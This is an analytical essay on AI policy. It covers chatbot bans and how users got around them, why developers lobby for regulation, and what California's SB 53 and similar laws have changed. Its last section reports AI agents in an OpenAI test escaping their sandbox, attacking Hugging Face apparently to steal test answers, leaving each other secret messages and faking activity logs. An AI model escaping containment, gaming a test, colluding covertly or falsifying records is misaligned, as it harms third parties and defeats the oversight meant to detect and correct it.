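A 9 per cent loss is far too large to reflect four weeks without a chatbot. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, losing a month's profit would reduce its value by only about 0.6 per cent. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The economists suggest that investors may have feared more regulation, in which case the estimate reflects confidence in Italian policy more than the usefulness of ChatGPT. Other bad news for Italian technology companies could have contributed, although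 shares in the same industries did not fall unusually far in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt.

Their evidence on financial analysts is stronger because they compare analysts who follow the same company. News about the company reaches all of them, but only those in Italy lost ChatGPT. The sample had 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies, and about a third of the analysts worked in Italy. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely, relative to those abroad, to issue a forecast for a company in a given month.

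Investors seem to have had less information as a result. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, which usually means traders are less sure what a share is worth. It widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, whom the ban did not affect.

In a later article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate. The ban may have been harder for analysts to evade than for independent programmers, because many employers forbid the tools needed to evade it on office computers. If so, such a ban works best on people with strict employers, who are unlikely to be the targets of a security measure.

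### Scientists without legal access

The longest-running restriction on ChatGPT is OpenAI's decision not to offer it in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The Chinese government restricts it too. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested how well these restrictions worked by looking for traces of ChatGPT in scientific writing.

The researchers had ChatGPT polish summaries of papers written before it existed, then trained a program to tell the original summaries from the polished ones. ChatGPT overused certain words at the time, such as "delve". They then ran the program on hundreds of thousands of preprints, papers that scientists post online before journal review.

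By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. Over the whole period, the gap was widest in biology and medicine, where the share of preprints that used ChatGPT was 7.9 percentage points higher (6.5 to 9.3) among scientists without legal access than among those with it. In computing, physics, mathematics and related fields, the share was 2.2 points higher (0.6 to 3.8).

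This is strong evidence of circumvention. The program wrongly flagged only 2 to 5 per cent of papers from before ChatGPT, far below 22 per cent. The gap also appeared before the end of August 2023, when the first major legal Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public.

Bao and colleagues go further and conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. A comparison between countries cannot establish that, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than others did. For example, if 28 per cent of Chinese preprints would have involved ChatGPT without the restrictions, the restrictions prevented about a fifth of that use, even though the actual figure of 22 per cent was twice the level elsewhere.

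They tried to deal with this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, since scientists there should need similar help with English. Use was again 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable (0.6 to 3.8). But China produced more than 80 per cent of the preprints from restricted countries, so this mostly compares China with a few neighbours such as South Korea. If Chinese scientists were under more pressure to publish in English, for example, that would hide an effect of the restrictions.

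Their data from ChatGPT's first ten weeks are cleaner in one way, because ChatGPT had no major public rival yet. They found no significant difference between countries with and without access, but hardly any scientists were using ChatGPT for preprints by then. Judging by the regression results, the program flagged about 3 per cent of biology and medicine papers, little more than its usual error rate, so even a perfectly effective restriction would have had almost no detectable effect.

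The restrictions could have had a moderate effect, but a very large one is unlikely. If they had halved Chinese use, it would have been about 45 per cent without them, four times the level in countries with access. A better test would follow the same countries through a change in the rules. For instance, OpenAI stepped up its blocking of users in countries it does not serve in July 2024. Researchers could compare Chinese and South Korean papers before and after that date, although many Chinese scientists had legal chatbots by then.

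These findings are relevant to the nationality rule that the Commerce Department imposed on Fable 5. If Anthropic had been able to block foreigners and keep serving Americans, some foreigners would probably have gained access anyway, as Chinese scientists did with ChatGPT.

### The only good chatbot and the best of several

Italy's ban took away the only good chatbot that most Italians could legally use, while Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 within minutes. Economic theory predicts that losing Fable 5 would therefore do less harm, and the results somewhat support this. Italian programmers probably produced a few per cent less code, and the people who lost Fable 5 showed no measurable decline.

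The two results are not directly comparable, however, because one concerns the amount of code and the other the share of pull requests that succeeded. Italians also had four months to get used to ChatGPT, while Fable 5 users had three days. Because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere, Hua could not compare its users with similar people who kept it. The comparison group had never used it, and may have differed from its users in ways that affected their work that summer.

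Hua's results don't show that Opus 4.8 was as useful to attackers as Fable 5, because most programmers were doing work that either model could handle. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software is much harder, and an attacker might succeed only with the better model.

### The missing evidence on misuse

All these studies cover people doing legitimate work, mostly in public and under their own accounts. None measures whether a ban reduced cyberattacks, fraud or other misuse, or what share of malicious users gave up, switched or evaded the restrictions. The harm formula depends on those shares, which may be very different from the shares among scientists and programmers.

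Anthropic could answer part of the question from its own records. Fable 5's filters were already blocking requests for hacking help before 12 June, so the company could check whether the accounts that sent them made similar requests to Opus 4.8 over the following weeks. It would need help from OpenAI and other rivals to find users who switched to their models, and nobody could trace users who downloaded a model and ran it themselves.

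## Why AI developers ask for regulation

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In 2026 Anthropic publicly called for binding federal rules, while privately giving congressional offices a draft bill that safety campaigners thought weaker than one already before Congress.

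Critics cite such contrasts as proof that developers want regulation only when it helps them, but there are other possible explanations. Developers may have changed their minds, or their lobbyists may have asked for less than the company wanted because nothing stronger could pass.

### What each motive predicts

Executives may ask for regulation because they fear a catastrophe, because they expect a commercial advantage, or both. A company seeking an advantage could want a law that costs its rivals more than it costs the company, or a mild law that prevents a harsher one.

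| Test | Sincere concern | Commercial advantage | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind the company that proposes it? | Yes, even where the company must change its behaviour | Only by requiring what it already does | Yes, if it binds rivals too |
| Does it exempt small firms? | Yes, if their models are too weak to be dangerous | Yes, if they do not compete with the company | Yes |
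| Does private lobbying match public statements? | Yes | No, private requests suit the company better | On the aim, but less so on costly details |
| Does support survive a cost? | Yes | No | Up to a point |

Some of these tests separate the motives poorly. A start-up far behind the frontier is neither dangerous nor much of a competitor, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both exempt it. Support for a rule that imposes costs on every developer also reveals little, since a company can gain if the rule hurts its rivals more. Support is most informative when only the company itself loses by it, for example by losing customers or a government's goodwill. Almost any record is consistent with mixed motives, so the tests can provide evidence against a purely sincere or purely cynical motive but cannot show how much each motive contributes.

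### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency to license AI models would have applied to OpenAI, which then had the most capable public model. He wanted to require a licence only above a capability threshold, so that start-ups and open-source projects could operate without one. But OpenAI risked little by making the request, because Congress was not close to creating the agency.

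In June 2023 TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a paper sent to the officials in September 2022, the company argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict duties. Critics thought OpenAI was asking for regulation in public while resisting it in private. However, OpenAI sent the paper eight months before the Senate hearing, and wanting licences for much stronger future models is consistent with wanting light rules for GPT-3. The paper does show that OpenAI resisted a rule that would soon have cost it money.

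OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with its call for licensing. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and developers could have been sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, objected that the federal government should set such rules and that a state law could drive developers out of California.

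Altman had already asked for a federal agency, so Kwon's argument was not new. It is less convincing because OpenAI did not then pursue a binding federal law. In March 2025, the company instead proposed that the White House shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the government.

In June 2026, OpenAI again proposed federal rules, this time in a blueprint for governing the most capable systems. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out the same week Altman met congressional leaders. That week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The bill would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal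 AI Regulatory Standard*. Several states were regulating AI by then, so a developer had a commercial reason to want one national law even if it also feared a catastrophe.

OpenAI has thus supported binding rules more strongly when they were distant than when legislators were about to vote on them. A company seeking commercial advantage would be expected to act this way, though Altman may also have grown more worried about losing to China.

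### Anthropic and the state laws

Anthropic moved towards supporting SB 1047 as the bill changed. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only with amendments, which included dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to penalise developers before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits likely outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

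*网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Amodei's own account, posted in December 2026. He wrote that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral or better, and that all the large companies hated the bill. So he sketched several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's sponsor, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor.

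Amodei may have been trying to save SB 1047, which no other big developer would support, or using the threat of opposition to remove the parts he disliked, or both. Commercial advantage alone is a poor explanation, because the amended bill still exposed Anthropic to lawsuits over a catastrophe. Most established developers also opposed the bill, which would be odd if it mainly protected them.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is weaker evidence of sincerity because the law required less of the company. Anthropic wrote at the time that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and it welcomed the exemptions for start-ups. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. That is plausible, because the most ambitious state bills failed while those mirroring industry practice became law, according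 to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS.

Anthropic then pushed for laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than SB 53, according to Amodei's post. He also believes the company played a key part in passing Illinois's law, which he calls the strongest in the country.

This campaign put Anthropic at odds with the White House. The company had already opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "too blunt", PYMNTS reported. Amodei considers political danger a disadvantage of supporting SB 53. It is uncertain how much the campaign hurt Anthropic, because the Pentagon hired the company in 2025 despite the campaign and later excluded it over contract terms.

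Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thinks Anthropic's other conduct undercuts its claims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists nine of Calvin's criticisms. One is that Anthropic abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Another is that it told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as a result of misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation.

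Amodei replied with examples of costly restraint, such as strict filters on biological questions, a delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some episodes better, but defended the change to its safety commitments as necessary flexibility. His examples show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue. But dropping the commitment to stop suggests a limit to what it will give up, because Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by stopping alone.

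### The money against regulation

More political money has gone into opposing AI regulation than into supporting it. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who prefer light national rules to a range of state laws. Its founding backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than the company's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

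Lobbying filings are less clear because, in the United States, they list the bills and subjects a company discussed but not which side it took. In 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. OpenAI's figure was nearly seven times its 2023 total, and Anthropic's was more than double. Meta also lobbies on privacy, advertising and children's safety, so the totals exaggerate its lead in AI lobbying.

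The opponents have commercial interests too. Meta has published open-weight models, so a duty to be able to shut a model down threatens it more than it does a company that only hosts its models. Meta opposed SB 1047 and set up its own political committees in 2025. Google also opposed the bill and in 2025 asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models, although it owns part of Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz says it defends start-ups, but it has invested in OpenAI, and SB 1047 would have exempted any start-up that spent less than $100 million on training a model.

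These companies can capture policy by preventing a law as well as by shaping one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a study published by RAND, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts reflect expert opinion rather than how often companies succeed, but they suggest that the usual accusation, that developers want too much regulation, describes only part of the problem.

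### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a state "regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

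Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further a month later. After Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a spying campaign, he told a worried senator that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. He said they wanted open-source models "regulated out of existence".

A law could favour Anthropic and OpenAI even if everyone who asked for it or wrote it was afraid of AI. Audits are a fixed cost, so they most burden challengers just above a size threshold. A developer that publishes its model's weights may also be unable to comply with a duty to monitor or recall the model.

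In his column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), Erick Erickson also discusses who would do the audits. Amodei has named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator, but Sacks says METR is closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. Erickson notes that the early Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund AI safety groups, and he expects the experts who advise any new regulator to come from non-profits with the same donors. He thinks regulation could hurt Meta most, because its open models could otherwise catch up with the best closed ones.

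The shared donors are a good reason to set rules on evaluators' independence, but they are weak evidence of a plot, because people who feared AI would naturally fund both safety research and a company that promised to be careful. Erickson also complains that Amodei's proposals leave out product liability, which would make Anthropic pay more if its products did more harm. Anthropic says its draft bill, which leaked a month later, would have left liability under state common law in place.

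The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules that burden open models to approval procedures so expensive that they keep generic drugs off the market. If American rules discouraged American open models, they could unintentionally leave more of the market to Chinese ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, started a campaign in 2025 because he thought the United States was losing its lead in them to China.

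In August 2026 Amodei replied on X that the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or training costs and cover only the most advanced models. The rules would therefore slow the frontier laboratories and leave room for smaller rivals, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026). This answers the complaint about start-ups well, but not the complaint about open models, because an open model at the frontier would be above any sensible threshold.

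Amodei was responding partly to the investor Gavin Baker. On a podcast co-hosted by Sacks, Baker had said that Amodei once predicted Anthropic might become the only private company in the world. According to Fortune (2026), Baker attributed the claim to several people he trusted. Anthropic denies that Amodei said it.

Sacks is not neutral either, since he made much of his fortune investing in technology companies (Gizmodo, *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*). In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips. But he acknowledged that its reasons might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). If so, his real disagreement with Anthropic is about the policy, and accusing the company of regulatory capture adds little to his argument.

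### Pacing and antitrust law

The accusation became more specific in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that frontier developers slow down together. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

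Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI within a day.

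AI developers that agree on a pace risk breaking the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. If four carmakers agreed to delay better cars, buyers would pay the same for worse cars. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. Sacks told developers to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to organise safety talks.

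Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) says their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

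Public statements are a weak basis for an antitrust case unless they amount to an agreement. A company that decides on its own to give evaluators access has made no agreement with its rivals. Companies may also legally campaign together for a law that slows them all. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by jointly seeking laws against the trucking industry, even if they wanted to destroy competition. Developers would therefore need an exemption only to set a common pace themselves. The critics are right that Congress could limit the pace without an exemption, but it may take longer to act than the companies would.

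Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the companies could maintain a cartel, because technology executives are too competitive and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. This is reassuring for consumers but bad for safety, because if Meta could take the others' customers by developing faster, it could also build a dangerous model first.

Amodei's motive is hard to infer from the proposal, because a common speed limit can serve both safety and profits, as it does in Gan's model. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage".

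Limits that Anthropic accepts alone are better evidence of sincere concern than its requests for regulation. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and will delay a major stage of training by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic has accepted alone is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Sincere concern can explain the gap, because waiting longer than everyone else could lose the company its lead without slowing the race much.

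Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the news. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. They may have expected a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors, or been reacting to something else.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is the most direct evidence of what the company asks for in private. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the conditions for blocking a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in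 which Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics.

| Subject | What the draft provides | Main objection | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Outside evaluators check frontier developers' models and practices. They certify themselves, and the developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result. | Evaluators will compete to be lenient | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
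| Reporting | Evaluators tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours | The government may have no other view inside the company | None reported |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which gives no deference to Commerce or the evaluators | The process is too slow and the burden of proof too high | Courts should guard against abuse, but the power must be usable |
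| Harm required | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law, and it is probably time to reconsider it |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights | States could no longer suspend a dangerous model | The wording was "not precise enough" and will change |
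| Later standards | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe | Only Congress could strengthen the rules | Later proposals may address some gaps |

The draft would bind Anthropic and other frontier developers, but each developer would choose and pay its own evaluator. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Banning fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, since an evaluator known for unfavorable findings could still lose its next contract.

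After the June order against Fable 5, Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved in decisions to block models. Under the draft's procedure, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to show a judge that the bypass created an imminent risk of disaster. He would probably have failed if Anthropic was right that the bypass revealed only minor, known flaws.

However, the draft might not have stopped the June order. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any agency other than Commerce from suspending a model, but Cimino says it leaves export controls and other national security powers in place, which would let Commerce issue a similar order again.

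The procedure looks worse if a model is dangerous. The draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin points out that it does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Cimino likened the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that workplace regulators can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that an AI failure may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

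Anthropic's public and private positions conflict most clearly on state laws. In June the company had said that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous (Quartz, 2026). Yet the draft would have overridden much of the Illinois law that Amodei is proud of helping to pass, and replaced outside audits under state law with evaluators who certify themselves. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. However, he considers its provisions on companies' security, models escaping control and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

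Anthropic described the draft more modestly as criticism grew. A spokesperson first said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino then called it a translation of the company's published framework, made for a few congressional offices that had asked what the ideas would look like as a bill. By December Amodei was saying it was not even a first draft, and that he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice. He took responsibility for the mistakes. But a congressional office that received the text in September could reasonably have treated it as Anthropic's opening offer.

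The draft is strong evidence that Anthropic protects its own interests, but it does not fit Sacks's accusation well. A permissioning regime requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The draft would instead let any developer, including Anthropic's rivals, release a model unless the government proved to a judge that disaster was imminent. Hashim's explanation is more convincing. He thinks Anthropic, having been targeted by a "capricious executive branch", wanted to protect itself from a repeat. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash came mainly from safety campaigners and put a company long seen as the safety-minded laboratory on the defensive.

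### What documents reveal about motive

Mixed motives best fit the records of both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic has given up more to support rules. OpenAI's leaders would have had little reason to offer voluntary cooperation in place of state laws in 2025 if they had wanted binding rules above all else. Anthropic would have had little reason to help save SB 1047 while its largest competitors fought it, or to anger the White House by campaigning for state laws, if it had wanted only commercial advantage. But a company concerned only with safety would not have circulated a bill that made its own models so hard to block.

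Documents cannot show how a developer's motives for seeking regulation combine, partly because people at the same company can act independently. Amodei says he never read a bill that his staff gave to Congress. Brockman funds opponents of state regulation while his colleagues at OpenAI write proposals for federal regulation. Even a private email in which an executive hoped regulation would burden a rival would not show that the executive doubted the danger of AI.

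Once a rule becomes law, its text also matters more than the motive of whoever proposed it. Self-certified evaluators would have a reason to please the developers that pay them, whether the clause allowing self-certification came from a cynic or from someone who fears human extinction. That incentive would weaken if Congress let the Commerce Department license and dismiss evaluators, even if the company that proposed the change only wanted to burden a competitor.

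## What developer-backed safety laws have changed

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the largest AI developers have since put more of their safety plans in writing. There is much less evidence that the law has changed how they build or test models. State officials said the most serious AI safety failure made public that summer fell outside the law's reporting rules.

### What SB 53 requires

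Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) lists the law's aims as setting guardrails for frontier models, building public trust and encouraging innovation. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law's approach "very light-touch".

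The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The National Law Review explains that when such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and how to contact the company. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. It must also publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators.

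The law doesn't set the safety standards a framework must contain, but a company has to follow the framework it publishes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also cover models that only the company's employees use.

Developers in both tiers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

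Anthropic endorsed the bill. In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the EU code, so its proposal would have added little to its duties.

### Similar laws elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reported that Illinois added annual independent audits and that its bill passed with broad support in the legislature. This table's details on the two laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

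Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | Developers of models above about 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue |
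| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Publish a framework; report incidents; annual outside audits from 2028 | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Developers' positions | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count instead | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour; a fund backed by OpenAI's president opposed its author | Anthropic in favour | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused |

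In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress write the substance of all three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

The maximum penalties differ greatly. California's is $1 million, as is New York's for a first violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $2 billion for a company earning at Anthropic's rate.

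Only SB 53 and the EU rules have any results to examine. As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

### What the laws added to voluntary frameworks

Most leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, so SB 53 is not the reason these frameworks exist. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

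*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best received 35 per cent of the available marks and the worst 8 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. That timing suggests the laws had some effect, but the deadlines were too close together to show how much was due to California's law.

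The institute also wrote that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical limits on risk, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it may judge the frameworks harshly. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned, also found that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds and that outsiders had done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

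SB 53 probably changed the legal force of developers' safety frameworks more than their contents. Before 2026, a developer could usually abandon a safety promise without legal consequences, but now it breaks the law if it ignores its published framework.

Companies can limit this effect by keeping their voluntary safety policy separate from the document they write to satisfy the law, so that they can weaken the first without changing the second. According to the website TensorFeed, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. In early 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own, which was in its voluntary policy.

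Vague wording in a developer's safety framework can also help it avoid the law's requirements. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached OpenAI's "high" cybersecurity risk level, which the group said required extra safeguards against deception and research sabotage by the model. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous".

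A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to write promises that are easy to keep. California could counter this by requiring specific tests or thresholds, but the framework would then no longer be the company's own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave experimental models a hacking test in an environment meant to have no open internet access. AI agents running on the models exploited a software flaw, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, apparently to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over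 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents. According to the law firm O'Melveny, these include unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

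Another part of the definition came closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking rather than deception, so a stricter regulator might have demanded a report.

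Even under a broader definition, a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a reporting duty depends on how well the company monitors its own models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack, says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

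State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the text of the vetoed bill supports him. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. It would also have required annual outside audits, although an auditor might have missed the flaw that the agents exploited.

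The investigation that did take place depended on OpenAI's permission. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected something irregular in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to judge its safeguards or how well it had handled the problem.

The EU's reporting rule seems to have missed incidents too. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about which incidents companies must report may be part of the reason.

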